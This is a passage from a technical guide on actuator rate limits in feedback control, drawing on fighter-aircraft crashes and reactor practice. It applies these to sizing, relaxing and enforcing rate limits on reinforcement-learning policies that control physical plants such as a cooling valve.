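In the cooling loop, $R$ is 0.1% per second. A request that swings 10% either way every 314 s has a maximum slope of 0.2% per second, twice the limit. The valve swings only 7.9% either way and reverses 33 s after the request does, a phase lag of 38°.

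Most of the lag builds up over a narrow range of request steepness. A request 25% steeper than the limit adds only 6° of lag, but one 100% steeper adds 38°. The approximation ignores the triangle's sharp corners, which matters little if the plant smooths them out. Marino and Sodja warn that the approximation is less reliable when the plant has resonances at higher frequencies.

### Why the loss of gain matters as well

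A feedback loop sustains an oscillation when a signal that travels once around it comes back the same size and in step with itself. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can take before this happens. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, give 45° as typical for an unstable fighter such as Saab's JAS 39 Gripen. A rate limiter adds 38° of lag when the request is twice as steep as the limit allows, and enough to use up the whole margin when the request is 2.2 times as steep.

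On an unstable plant, the limiter's loss of gain can cause instability even when its lag alone would not. With the controller $u = -kx$, the earlier plant $dx/dt = ax + bu$ becomes $dx/dt = (a - bk)x$, which is stable only if $bk$ is larger than $a$. A phase margin of 45° corresponds to $bk = 1.41a$. If the limiter cuts the gain to 0.64, $bk$ effectively falls to $0.90a$ and the plant diverges, although a lag of 38° alone would have left it stable. As $x$ grows, the controller requests faster actuator movements and the gain falls further, so $x$ keeps growing.

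On a stable plant, lower gain often reduces oscillation. The exception is a controller that accumulates past errors, as most industrial controllers do to remove steady offsets. Suppose such a controller runs the cooling loop and requests 4% more valve opening per degree of error, plus 0.2% per second per degree for as long as the error lasts. Without a rate limit, the loop settles smoothly after any disturbance that doesn't drive the valve to the end of its travel.

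With the limit of 0.1% per second, the loop still settles after a sudden 1 °C rise in $T_0$ (the temperature with the valve shut), because the controller never commands the valve to move faster than the limit. If $T_0$ rises by 5 °C instead, the valve has to move from 40% to 50%, which takes 100 s. By then the accumulated error has raised the commanded position well above 50%, so the valve carries on to 60%. It then swings back to 38%, and each swing is larger than the last. The swings stop growing only when the valve travels between fully shut and fully open, in a limit cycle with a period of about 35 minutes that takes the temperature 24 °C above and below its target.

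The slow-input bound holds throughout, since the temperature stays within 3 °C of the steady state for the current opening. The position limit keeps the swings finite. A tighter rate limit would make this controller more fragile, because the disturbance needed to set off growing swings shrinks in proportion to $R$.

### The Gripen and YF-22 crashes

The Gripen is unstable below the speed of sound. According to *Positivt innehåll*, a 1994 article on the findings of a Swedish parliamentary commission, it can become uncontrollable within about a second unless its computer keeps correcting its pitch. The computer and the pilot use the same control surfaces, which can move only so fast, so a pilot who demands rapid movement can leave the computer unable to move them quickly enough to stabilise the aircraft.

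The first prototype crashed in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during an air display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The same pilot was flying both times. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the report on the second crash by SHK, Sweden's accident investigation board, attributes both crashes to flaws in the control system. *Positivt innehåll* adds that the flaws were different, so the 1993 findings do not explain the 1989 crash.

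In 1993 the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully to the right while leaving a slow turn. The pilot reversed the stick before the aircraft was level, but it still rolled about 20° too far. The reversal drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, which lengthened the delay between stick and response, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. When the pilot pulled the stick back, the delayed stabilising commands happened to act in the same direction, and the nose rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it. This took about 2.5 seconds. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, mostly fairly minor.

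*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Research Council, 1997) reports that the effective delay from stick to pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. It was part of an American study of accidents in which pilot and aircraft work against each other.

SHK describes the cause as an imbalance in which the pilot could demand more than the surfaces could deliver in time, and nothing in the control system limited the demand. Saab had already established that the aircraft could stall in this way, but considered the margin sufficient because a pilot would not normally fly like that. SHK found this judgement reasonable, but thought the known effects of rate limiting should have prompted a deeper analysis.

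The aircraft had a warning light for control surfaces moving at their maximum rate, but it came on only after the aircraft had become uncontrollable. This was partly because designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, without checking how the delay would affect each one. A few months earlier, evaluators had found this warning a nuisance and recommended lowering its level or removing it.

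The cause of the 1992 crash of the YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, is less clear. Marino and Sodja attribute it to oscillations caused by rate limiting. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) instead links it to a control system whose response per degree of stick movement increased for larger movements. A pilot making small, precise movements may then find that one larger movement gives the loop too much gain to be stable. The two mechanisms can act together, so the YF-22 crash is weaker evidence about rate limits than the 1993 Gripen crash.

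### Does rate limiting start oscillations or only worsen them?

The National Research Council notes that most recorded cases of severe oscillation between pilot and aircraft include extensive rate limiting. That alone does not prove that rate limiting starts the oscillation, because any large oscillation will eventually push an actuator to its maximum speed. The usual explanation was that other delays started the oscillation and rate limiting made it worse.

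Flight tests of an F-14 suggest that a rate limit can also help start an oscillation. The team was testing a backup control module that reduced the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew this might cause oscillations, so the pilot approached a tanker aircraft in small steps, checking the handling at each distance. The handling remained excellent up to about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. As soon as the probe touched the basket, the F-14 began to oscillate violently, and it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90° before the probe came free.

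On a later flight that ended in a similar way, the instruments recorded a threefold increase in the pilot's stick movements just before contact. The pilot had been flying in formation with the tanker until the last 2 or 3 feet, and then had to aim at the basket itself, to within inches. The tighter rate limit made the aircraft vulnerable to oscillation, and the pilot's sudden change of technique set it off.

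The National Research Council also calculated how this could happen in an aircraft that normally handles very well. A pilot working hard at a precise task may leave a phase margin of only about 25° while the actuator is already close to its limit. Increasing the size of the pilot's movements by a further 10 to 20% can then remove the margin, which has the same effect as suddenly adding a delay of 0.12 s. The calculation depends on the loop already being close to instability, and a loop with a large margin would need a much larger increase.

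Saab's own simulations provide similar evidence. Pilots landed in steadily increasing turbulence, which forced them to make larger corrections. SHK reports that once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task moving at their maximum speed, the pilots needed very extensive compensation to keep control. The turbulence also made the task harder, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the rate limit.

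These results support the view that rate limiting can make a loop with a small stability margin oscillate. They also cast doubt on testing in small steps, since there was no sign of trouble in the F-14 until the pilot made larger demands.

### Limiters that turn on time

With an ordinary limiter, the actuator reverses late because it keeps moving toward the requested position until it reaches it. A phase-compensated limiter reverses the actuator when the request reverses, even if the actuator has not caught up.

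Saab adopted such a design for the Gripen. Its software already limited the commands to the hydraulic actuators to keep the actuators below their maximum speed, but the software limiters added lag. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe a method that compensates for this lag with feedback inside the limiter, whereas earlier methods used switching logic or feedforward (corrections calculated from the incoming request alone). They report that the method drastically improved stability margins. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) presents the same method.

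Flight International reported on the first 30 test flights of Saab's revised software. The software's filters restricted the pilot's pitch, roll and yaw commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. According to the magazine, the filters eliminated the phase delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick.

No compensation can restore the lost gain, because an actuator with maximum speed $R$ cannot produce a sinusoidal component larger than $4R/(\pi\omega)$, and the ordinary limiter already produces that much when it is fully saturated. In the simple unstable plant above, a gain of 0.64 would be too low even with no lag. The actuator may also end up away from the requested position. For example, if the request rises quickly by 30% and then dips by 1%, a limiter that responds only to direction closes the valve when it should keep opening it. A practical design must therefore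 bring the actuator back to the request once the rapid movement is over.

Another option is to tell the pilot when the actuator reaches its maximum speed. In some older aircraft, the stick became harder to move at that point, but fly-by-wire aircraft lack the mechanical connection that caused this. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, tested artificial stick forces and automatic reductions in the response to the stick as replacements. Some of the tests used a Learjet converted to imitate other aircraft.

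### Adding an acceleration limit

Engineers sometimes limit an actuator's acceleration as well as its speed so that it starts and stops gently. Physical actuators have an acceleration limit anyway, because their force or torque is finite. Marino and Sodja calculated that, as the requests become faster, the lag approaches 90° with either limit alone and 180° with both.

An acceleration limit that would have no effect by itself can add a lot of lag when combined with a rate limit. Suppose a sinusoidal request has a peak rate twice the rate limit and a peak acceleration equal to the acceleration limit. The rate limiter turns the sine into a triangle wave, and the actuator needs time to round off the sharp corners. By Marino and Sodja's formulas, the total lag rises from 38° to 67°, well beyond a 45° margin, while the gain falls only from 0.64 to 0.61.

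They also looked for jump resonance, in which a loop driven at a single frequency can oscillate at either of two amplitudes and a disturbance can knock it from the smaller to the larger. In a simple loop with low gain, a rate limit of 5 degrees per second alone never caused these jumps, but adding an acceleration limit between about 12 and 198 degrees per second squared made them possible. Higher acceleration limits had too little effect to cause jumps, and the jumps also disappeared with lower ones.

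In a model of a flexible wing whose aileron counteracts gusts, the jumps could occur at 16.7 Hz and above with a rate limit of 400 degrees per second. An acceleration limit of 3,620 degrees per second squared lowered this threshold to 2.3 Hz. Saturation sometimes made the loads at the wing root larger than they would have been without a controller. These are predictions from describing functions, which Marino and Sodja recommend for finding dangerous conditions but not for proving stability. Someone who adds an acceleration limit to protect a gearbox should recalculate the phase margin with both limits in place.

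### From pilots to learned policies

The describing function applies whether a pilot or a learned policy produces the requests, so a policy that reacts strongly to errors can oscillate for the same reason a pilot can. Like the pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft, a policy that observes only the plant has no direct sign that the actuator is lagging behind. The actuator's actual position is easy to add to the policy's inputs, and an agent that trains with the limiter in place can then learn to allow for the delay.

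A pilot's habits change under pressure, as the F-14 flights showed, but a trained policy with fixed weights responds the same way every time, so engineers can test it repeatedly with the same large disturbance. During learning, however, the policy keeps changing, and a phase margin measured earlier may no longer apply. Exploration also makes it unsafe to assume, as Saab did, that extreme demands will not occur.

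When an agent adds its actions to those of a stabilising controller, the two share the actuators, much as the Gripen's control surfaces were shared. If one limiter acts on the sum, an agent that commands fast movements can use up the speed that the stabilising controller needs. The National Research Council reports that designers use limiters to ration each function's share of the command for this reason. In a learning system, designers can do the same by limiting the agent's contribution before the addition, which leaves enough actuator speed for the stabilising controller.

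The danger of runaway applies only to unstable plants. On a stable plant such as the cooling loop, a valve oscillation with period $P$ has an amplitude of at most $RP/4$, whatever the policy does. At a period of 100 s this is 2.5%, which moves the temperature by less than 1.25 °C either way. A small enough rate limit therefore keeps fast oscillations small, but a position limit is needed to do the same for slow ones like the 35-minute cycle above.

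A rate limit can even reduce oscillation under a crude policy that requests a fully open valve when the loop is too warm and a shut one when it is too cold. If the policy acts every 10 s and the target needs a 50% opening, the temperature swings 2.1 °C either side of the target without a rate limit, and about 0.2 °C with a limit of 1% per step. This policy does not accumulate error, so the valve reverses direction at the first reading on the other side of the target.

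### Signs of rate saturation in logged data

To detect the problem, the log must contain both the requested action and the one the actuator carried out, at every control step. An engineer can then look for these signs:

- **A sawtooth actuator trace.** The applied action has straight sides of slope $\pm R$ and sharp corners, even when the request is smooth. Its amplitude should be close to $RP/4$.
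- **Applied actions that trail the requested ones.** The actuator peaks after the request does, and reverses where the two curves cross. Dividing the delay by the period and multiplying by 360° gives the lag, to compare with the phase margin.
- **Increments that pile up at the limit.** A histogram shows many steps of exactly $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$. Saab's figure of 2% came from a piloted fighter and is no threshold for other plants, but a rising share is a reason to investigate.
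- **A response that depends on size.** The plant settles after small disturbances and keeps swinging after large ones.
- **Swings that slow down as they grow.** In the National Research Council's example, the oscillation had a frequency of 3.5 radians per second, compared with 5 for the same loop at the edge of instability without rate limiting.

Saturation without oscillation can be harmless. After a large setpoint change, the actuator may move at its rate limit in one direction for many steps and then stop. White exploration noise also produces many increments at the limit, but they change sign at no regular interval. Saturation is worrying when it alternates direction at a regular interval and the requests grow larger.

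An alarm for this pattern has to act before the plant gets out of control. The cooling loop has several minutes to spare, so its alarm can wait for two or three reversals, but on the Gripen a one-second delay was too long.

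## Choosing the size of the limit

A rate limit must be low enough to protect the hardware, keep the plant near its steady state and leave time for an alarm to work, but high enough for the controller to follow ordinary changes in load. Each requirement sets a numerical bound on $R$, so an engineer can calculate a range for it before the agent starts acting.

### From four requirements to one number

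The first step is to find the actuator's maximum speed. A data sheet usually gives it, but timing a full stroke in both directions under load is more reliable. The agent's limit should lie well below this speed. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a flight controller whose thresholds for the change in command are much smaller than the actuators' rate limits. The training method discourages large changes without forbidding them, so the commands still exceed the thresholds in short, periodic peaks. The wide gap keeps those peaks from overloading the actuators. If the example valve's motor needs 100 s for a full stroke, it can move at 1% per second, and 0.5% per second is a reasonable ceiling for the agent.

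Next, the engineer decides how far the plant may stray from its steady state. In the cooling loop this distance is at most $KR\tau$, so a permitted distance $D$ gives $R \le D/(K\tau)$. On many plants $K$ and $\tau$ change with the valve opening and the load, and the calculation should use the opening and load that make $K\tau$ largest.

The third upper bound comes from the time the alarm and the fallback controller need to respond. It depends on the margin $M$ between the alarm temperature and the highest safe temperature, and on the reaction time $t_r$ from crossing the alarm temperature to the fallback's first action.

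The lower bound has a precedent in nuclear power. According to the US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), designers usually cap the normal speed of control rods to make accidents less severe. The rods must still move fast enough to offset the fastest normal rise in reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow), which usually occurs when xenon, a neutron absorber, burns off at full power. In the cooling loop, the valve must open at 0.02% per second or faster to keep up with a heat load that raises $T_0$ by 0.01 °C per second.

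| Requirement | Formula | Value for the cooling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most half the motor's speed of 1% per second | $R \le R_{\text{motor}}/2$ | at most 0.5% per second |
| Stay within 3 °C of the steady state | $R \le D/(K\tau)$ | at most 0.1% per second |
| Stop within a 6 °C margin after a 60 s reaction | $R \le M/(K(t_r+\tau))$ | at most 0.1% per second |
| Follow a drift $d$ of 0.01 °C per second | $R \ge d/K$ | at least 0.02% per second |

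Any value between 0.02 and 0.1% per second satisfies all four bounds. If the lower bound exceeds one of the upper bounds, no rate limit can satisfy them all, and the engineer has to change something else. A faster alarm or a lower alarm temperature raises the third bound. Alternatively, a conventional controller can follow the load while the agent makes only small, slow corrections to the controller's output.

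### How much margin a reaction uses

If a faulty policy shuts the example valve from fully open in one step, the temperature at first rises at $100K/\tau$, or about 50 °C per minute, and is almost 32 °C higher after 60 s. If the valve moves at 0.1% per second, the temperature never rises faster than $KR$ = 0.05 °C per second, or 3 °C per minute, so a response to the alarm that takes 60 s uses up to 3 °C of margin. This is more than the 1.1 °C calculated earlier for the first minute of a fault, because the temperature may already be rising at nearly the maximum rate when it reaches the alarm.

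The temperature keeps rising after the fallback takes over, because the temperature can still be up to 3 °C below the steady state for the current valve opening. How much further it rises depends on how the fallback sets the valve.

| Fallback's action after 60 s | Further rise | Total margin used |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the valve still | 3.0 °C | 6.0 °C |
| Opens it at 0.1% per second | 0.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
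| Opens it at 1% per second | 0.1 °C | 3.1 °C |

The third bound above assumes the first of these actions. If the fallback instead reverses the valve at the agent's own rate limit, the further rise is $KR\tau(1-\ln 2)$, and the same 6 °C margin allows $R$ to be about 0.15% per second.

The reaction time must include the delay in every part of the safety system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the sensor, alarm, operator and output equipment as parts of one safety function. An automatic system has no operator, but the other delays still add up. If the temperature sensor lags by 15 s, the alarm needs three readings taken 10 s apart and the switch takes one more control step, these delays can take up to 55 of the 60 s.

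It also matters when the clock starts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, measures from the failure to the hazardous event. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start from the alarm instead:

$$\text{time available} = \frac{\text{hazardous value} - \text{alarm value}}{\text{rate of change}}.$$

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) likewise separates the full period from the part that remains after the plant reaches the point where a protective system trips. Suppose the cooling loop runs at 20 °C, with an alarm at 24 °C and a safe limit of 30 °C. If the valve starts to close at 0.1% per second, the temperature reaches the alarm point after 134 s and the limit after 259 s. That leaves 125 s to react, close to the 120 s that the formula gives. An engineer who allowed the full 259 s for the reaction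 would be counting on about twice the time available.

A human operator needs far longer to respond. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline of at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. They calculated the time available for faults in a distillation column at a planned para-xylene plant, first with the formula and then with a dynamic simulation. In the three cases they describe, the available time was well below the guideline, so they concluded that an alarm to an operator would not be effective protection. The matching design rule in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* is to set alarm levels so that operators can finish responding before the situation escalates.

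For the cooling loop, a 20-minute response and a 6 °C margin would require a rate limit of 0.0095% per second. At that rate, a full stroke would take almost three hours, and the valve could not keep up with the heat-load drift of 0.01 °C per second. The loop therefore needs an automatic fallback, and the operator can only be a second line of defence.

The calculation changes for a plant that drifts, such as the tank described earlier, where the level rises ever faster while the valve keeps opening. If the alarm is 10% above the normal level, the level reaches it after 141 s and rises another 10% during the 60 s reaction time. If the alarm is 20% above normal, the level rises another 14% during the same reaction time. For both drifting and unstable plants, a simulation should therefore start from the fault and run until the fallback has stopped the rise.

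### Stating the limit per second

Suppose an engineer sets $\Delta$ = 1% for the cooling loop's 10 s step, and a colleague later shortens the step so the agent can react sooner.

| Control step | Rate that $\Delta$ = 1% permits | Largest distance from steady state | Time for a full stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1% per second | 30 °C | under 2 minutes |
| 10 s | 0.1% per second | 3.3 °C | 17 minutes |
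| 60 s | 0.017% per second | 0.8 °C | 100 minutes |

Every row uses the same configured step limit, but the one-second controller has lost nine-tenths of its protection and the 60-second controller cannot follow the load. The safest practice is to store the rate limit $R$ and calculate the step limit $\Delta = Rh$ from the actual control interval $h$.

A trained policy may not work at the new step length even if the conversion is correct. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up robot policies by merging successive increments into larger ones. When they requested double speed on ten simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 89% to 61%. The robot also moved faster, so step length alone may not explain the drop, but the result is reason enough to retest a policy after changing its interval.

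### Adding a position limit

A policy under a rate limit can still reach every setting, and the actuator drifts most easily when the agent's action is itself an increment. If a policy moves the example valve by 1% every 10 s in a random direction, the valve is typically 19% from its starting point after an hour. A slight bias averaging 0.1% per step in one direction, a tenth of what the limit permits, moves the valve 36% in an hour and the temperature 18 °C, although no single increment would look suspicious in the log.

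Nuclear regulation pairs the two limits for a similar reason. A US design criterion listed in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) requires limits on both the amount and the rate of any increase in reactivity, so that an accident cannot damage the reactor's pressure boundary or seriously impair core cooling.

The engineer sets the position limit from the steady states, confining the agent to valve openings that keep the temperature safe under both the lightest and the heaviest load. If no opening is safe under both, either the limits have to change with the load or a conventional controller has to handle the load.

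### Whether to exempt the fallback controller

Many learning systems use the Simplex architecture, which engineers first devised for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that a monitor decides at each moment whether an untrusted, high-performance controller may act or a safe one must take over. The monitor must switch while the plant is still in a state from which the safe controller can recover it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well the engineer has characterised these recoverable states.

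A slower fallback can recover from fewer situations, as on the unstable plants described earlier. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) describes a wheeled robot whose backup controller turns away from an obstacle and drives off at full speed. This protects the robot only against obstacles that move and turn more slowly than the robot can.

In general, the software limit on the agent should not apply to the fallback. How much this exemption helps depends on the plant. In the cooling loop, a fallback ten times faster lowers the temperature peak by only 0.8 °C, although it also undoes a long valve movement in a tenth of the time. On an unstable plant, recovery can be impossible without the exemption.

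Exempting the fallback from the limit entirely has drawbacks too. A fallback that opens the example valve by 30% at once cools the loop at up to 15 °C per minute, and frequent false alarms would bring back the sudden movements that the limit was meant to prevent. A good compromise is to give the fallback a separate, faster limit, as reactors do. DOE's handbook treats normal rod motion separately from a scram, the emergency insertion of the rods. Designers choose the scram speed to protect the reactor in every transient they expect during its life.

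The monitor must account for the fallback's speed. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, do this for a four-legged robot whose speed command cannot drop to zero instantly. Before each action, their filter predicts a stopping manoeuvre in which the command decays gradually, and checks 20 future moments against 120 distance readings. It alters the action if the robot would no longer have room to stop. Their safety proof applies to a continuous, simplified model of the robot. On two real courses, the robot completed 73% and 77% of its runs, so testing is still necessary.

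### Limits that depend on direction

The limit can be looser in a direction of movement that is always safe. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes an early example, in which a robot arm was trained to push a flexible clip into its housing. The agent chose target velocities five times per second. A safety layer running a thousand times per second adjusted them according to the contact force and limited how quickly the arm could speed up, but let it stop quickly.

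Since the action was a velocity, this limited acceleration, with an exception for braking. It suited a slow arm on a fixed base, which can safely stop at almost any moment. Vecerik and colleagues say that the limit made control more stable, but they report no trial without it, and the force adjustment was also in use. The robot is therefore a useful design precedent but only weak evidence that the limit helps.

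The safe direction to move a cooling valve depends on the hazard. If overheating is dangerous and overcooling is merely wasteful, the agent could open the valve at 1% per second but close it at only 0.1% per second. These limits would be wrong for a loop that can freeze, because the temperature could fall by up to 30 °C per minute.

Unequal limits also shift the average position of an actuator when the request oscillates. Suppose the policy alternately requests openings of 60% and 40% every 10 s, starting from 50%. With a limit of 1% per step both ways, the valve alternates between 51% and 50%. With limits of 10% per step for opening and 1% for closing, it opens to 60%, closes to 59%, and returns to 60%. The average request is 50%, but the loop runs almost 5 °C colder than a 50% opening would make it. Exploration noise has the same effect, and an agent that records only its requests will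 learn the wrong relationship between valve opening and temperature.

### Steps that shrink near a safety boundary

A fixed limit is equally strict in the middle of the safe range and at its edge. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) let an agent take large steps far from a safety boundary and small ones close to it. They applied this to the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric car.

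The agent chooses a setpoint for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant has cooled below its condensing temperature. The right amount of subcooling maximises efficiency, but more of it also raises the pressure at the compressor outlet, which must stay below a limit. If $h$ is the pressure margin that remains, the method calculates a barrier function

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\left(\frac{\gamma h}{1+\gamma h}\right),$$

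which grows steeply as $h$ approaches zero. Below a tiny margin $\xi$, $B$ keeps the large value it has at $\xi$. When the agent moves beyond the highest setpoint it has tried, towards the boundary, its step is

$$\Delta a = \frac{\varepsilon}{B}, \qquad \varepsilon = 30.$$

The 2025 paper probably lists the values of $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ the wrong way round, so the published settings should be checked before reuse. The listed values, $\zeta$ = 10 and $\gamma$ = 0.0005, give a $B$ of 0.8 at a margin of 1 bar, but the paper states 170. Exchanging them gives 191, which is much closer. The step is then 1.5 °C at a margin of 10 bar and 0.16 °C at 1 bar, or about 0.15 °C of subcooling per bar of remaining margin over this range.

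This rule is safe only if the pressure does not rise too steeply with subcooling. In the simulated test, the last bar of margin corresponded to 1.3 °C of subcooling, so each outward step near the boundary used about 12% of that margin. On a plant where one degree of subcooling raised the pressure by 7 bar, a single step would cross the boundary. Garg and colleagues present their method as needing no model of the plant, but they warn that a large $\varepsilon$ can violate the constraint. Choosing $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at least a rough idea of how strongly the pressure responds.

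Three ways of exploring were compared in simulation, all starting at 15 °C of subcooling. The pressure limit was at 25 °C, and the most efficient setpoint was 24 °C.

| Exploration method | Setpoints tried | Time | Stayed within the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking steps | 18 | 1.5 hours | yes |
| Random choice | 25 | 2.08 hours | no |
| Largest uncertainty first | 22 | 1.83 hours | no |

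The agent with shrinking steps stopped at 23.7 °C, with about 1 bar of margin left, and lost only 0.1% of the best possible reward. The two other agents could choose any temperature from 3 to 40 °C and had no information about the pressure limit, so their violations are unsurprising. The comparison also gives only one result per method, although random exploration varies from run to run. Most importantly for choosing a limit, it doesn't include an agent with a small fixed step, which might have been just as safe.

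### The vehicle tests and their assumptions

Garg and colleagues then ran the method on a car in a climatic chamber. Their 2025 paper covers two pressure limits at an air temperature of 35 °C. A 2026 follow-up by Garg, Silvas and Willems, *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, reports three operating points. The first two have the same conditions and final setpoints as the earlier tests, so only the third, at 40 °C and higher humidity, appears to be new.

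At all three points, the agent settled after seven or eight setpoints, came within 2% of the best efficiency and kept the pressure within its limit. The existing controller, which an engineer had calibrated with lookup tables, also came within 2%, and was closer than the agent at the third point. The new method reduced calibration time over the whole development process by 69%. Most of this reduction comes from not building and tuning a simulation model, so the figure can't be used to judge the step rule.

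These runs hardly tested the shrinking steps because the best setpoints, between 14.4 and 16 °C, were close to the starting point of 15 °C, while the pressure limits lay between 21.2 and 25.3 °C. At the second operating point, the agent took one barrier-limited step outwards, from 18 to 18.7 °C, and turned back because it predicted no efficiency gain there. An agent moved up to the boundary only in simulation.

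The method also depends on several conditions:

- **A stabilising controller already runs the plant.** It moves the expansion valve to reach each setpoint. A conventional safety algorithm handled two other constraints in the vehicle tests.
- **The engineer knows a safe starting setpoint.** The agent first tries one fixed step on either side of it, before the barrier has any influence. On the car this step was 3 °C, because the controller responded poorly to the 0.5 °C used in simulation.
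- **The pressure changes in one direction as the setpoint rises.** Otherwise the agent could not tell which way the boundary lies.
- **Operating conditions stay constant.** A hotter day moves the boundary, and the agent must learn again.
- **The agent judges each setpoint after the plant has settled.** It waits until the subcooling has stayed near the setpoint for 120 s, then averages the measurements over 60 s. A brief pressure peak on the way does not enter the barrier value.

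The car's controller also limits how fine a step can usefully be. Garg and colleagues treated subcooling as settled when it was within 1 °C of the setpoint, but close to the boundary the formula gives steps of 0.16 °C, so the controller's error could move the plant further than the agent's step.

### Why a step between settled setpoints is not a rate limit

Garg and colleagues' rule limits how far away the next setpoint may be, but not how fast the actuator moves there, as a rate limit would. When the agent chooses a setpoint, the change takes effect immediately, and the inner controller moves the valve as fast as its own settings allow. The rule also applies only to outward steps into untried territory, so it did not restrict a single step from 10.9 to 3 °C, away from the boundary, in one vehicle test.

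In the cooling loop, the agent could move the valve by 2% every five minutes and measure the temperature just before each move. The valve's average speed would be only 0.0067% per second. Moving steadily at that speed would keep the temperature within 0.2 °C of its steady state, but each 2% jump would put the temperature 1 °C away. The advantage is that the agent would see almost the full effect of each move before making the next, so it could stop if the margin were shrinking faster than expected. An agent that moves every 10 s chooses its next move when only 15% of the last one's effect has appeared.

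Waiting makes sense for finding the best setting of a plant under constant conditions. An agent that must respond to disturbances from moment to moment cannot wait, so it needs a limit that acts continuously. Such a limit can also tighten near danger. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes one for a robot that assembles parts, where the largest permitted force shrinks as soon as the robot measures contact. This limits the size of the force, but an engineer can apply the same principle to a rate.

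In the cooling loop, let $m$ be the number of degrees left before the highest safe temperature, and limit the speed at which the valve may close to

$$R_{\text{close}} = \min\left(0.1,\ \frac{m}{4K\tau}\right) \text{ \% per second}.$$

The usual rate limit of 0.1% per second applies while the temperature is at least 12 °C below the safe limit. The rate limit falls to 0.05% per second when the margin is 6 °C and to 0.008% when it is 1 °C. The factor of 4 allows for the pending rise, which is the warming still to come from valve movements already made. The loop's equation shows that no policy can push the temperature past the safe limit if the heat load is constant, measurement is continuous, and the pending rise is at most half the margin when the rule takes effect. The usual rate limit ensures this last condition, since it keeps the pending rise to 3 °C and the rule takes effect at a margin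 of 12 °C.

A slow sensor would require a larger factor. A growing heat load is harder to handle because it can push the temperature past the limit even after the valve has stopped closing. The agent must therefore still be able to open the valve, and the fallback controller must open it if the agent does not.

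## Enforcing the limit at every step

A rate limit protects the plant only if no command can exceed it, including commands from an untrained network or from exploration noise. Software can guarantee this because it knows at each step exactly which actions are allowed. With the actuator at $a_{t-1}$ and position limits $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, the allowed range is

$$\max(a_{\min},\ a_{t-1}-\Delta)\ \le\ a_t\ \le\ \min(a_{\max},\ a_{t-1}+\Delta).$$

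For the example valve, with a limit of 1% per 10 s step, the range is 49 to 51% when the valve is at 50%, and 98.6 to 100% when it is at 99.6%. Several methods keep the action inside this range. They are about equally safe, but an agent learns much better with some than with others.

### Increments and clipping

The policy can output an increment instead of a position. It produces a number $m_t$ between −1 and 1, and the software computes

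$$a_t = \text{clip}(a_{t-1} + \Delta\, m_t,\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}),$$

where clip returns its first argument if that lies between the two bounds, and otherwise the nearer bound. The learner records $m_t$ as its action. An output of zero leaves the valve where it is, so a new network, whose outputs are usually close to zero, barely moves the valve at first. A new policy that outputs positions would typically send the valve towards the middle of its range. The price is the drift described earlier.

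Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, used increments to control a simulated polymer reactor. Every 30 minutes the agent changes the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. They chose increments to help the agent learn which way to move, not to limit how fast the actuators move. Like the self-heating reactor described earlier, this one needs position limits to keep it away from runaway. Runaway starts at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above the reactor's target temperatures.

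An existing policy that outputs positions needs only a clip between it and the actuator. If $\hat a_t$ is the position the policy requests,

$$a_t = \text{clip}(\hat a_t,\ a_{t-1}-\Delta,\ a_{t-1}+\Delta),$$

followed by a second clip to the position limits. The order of the two clips does not matter as long as the actuator starts within its position limits. If an operator lowers the valve's upper limit to 70% while the valve stands at 80%, no action satisfies both limits. The software then needs an explicit rule, such as closing the valve at the full permitted rate until it is back in range.

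The limiter must be the last piece of software before the actuator. Durkin and colleagues adjust each action after the policy chooses it, using a second network that estimates how far the action would leave the reactor from its targets. They make a final clip optional, but guaranteeing a rate limit would require it, because the adjustment can make an increment larger. Exploration noise can also make an increment larger, so it must be added before the limiter.

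With several actuators, clipping each increment separately can change the direction of the combined movement. Suppose a policy outputs +4% for one valve and +1% for another, and each has a limit of 1%. Clipping moves both valves by 1%. Dividing both increments by four preserves their proportion, but the second valve moves by only 0.25%.

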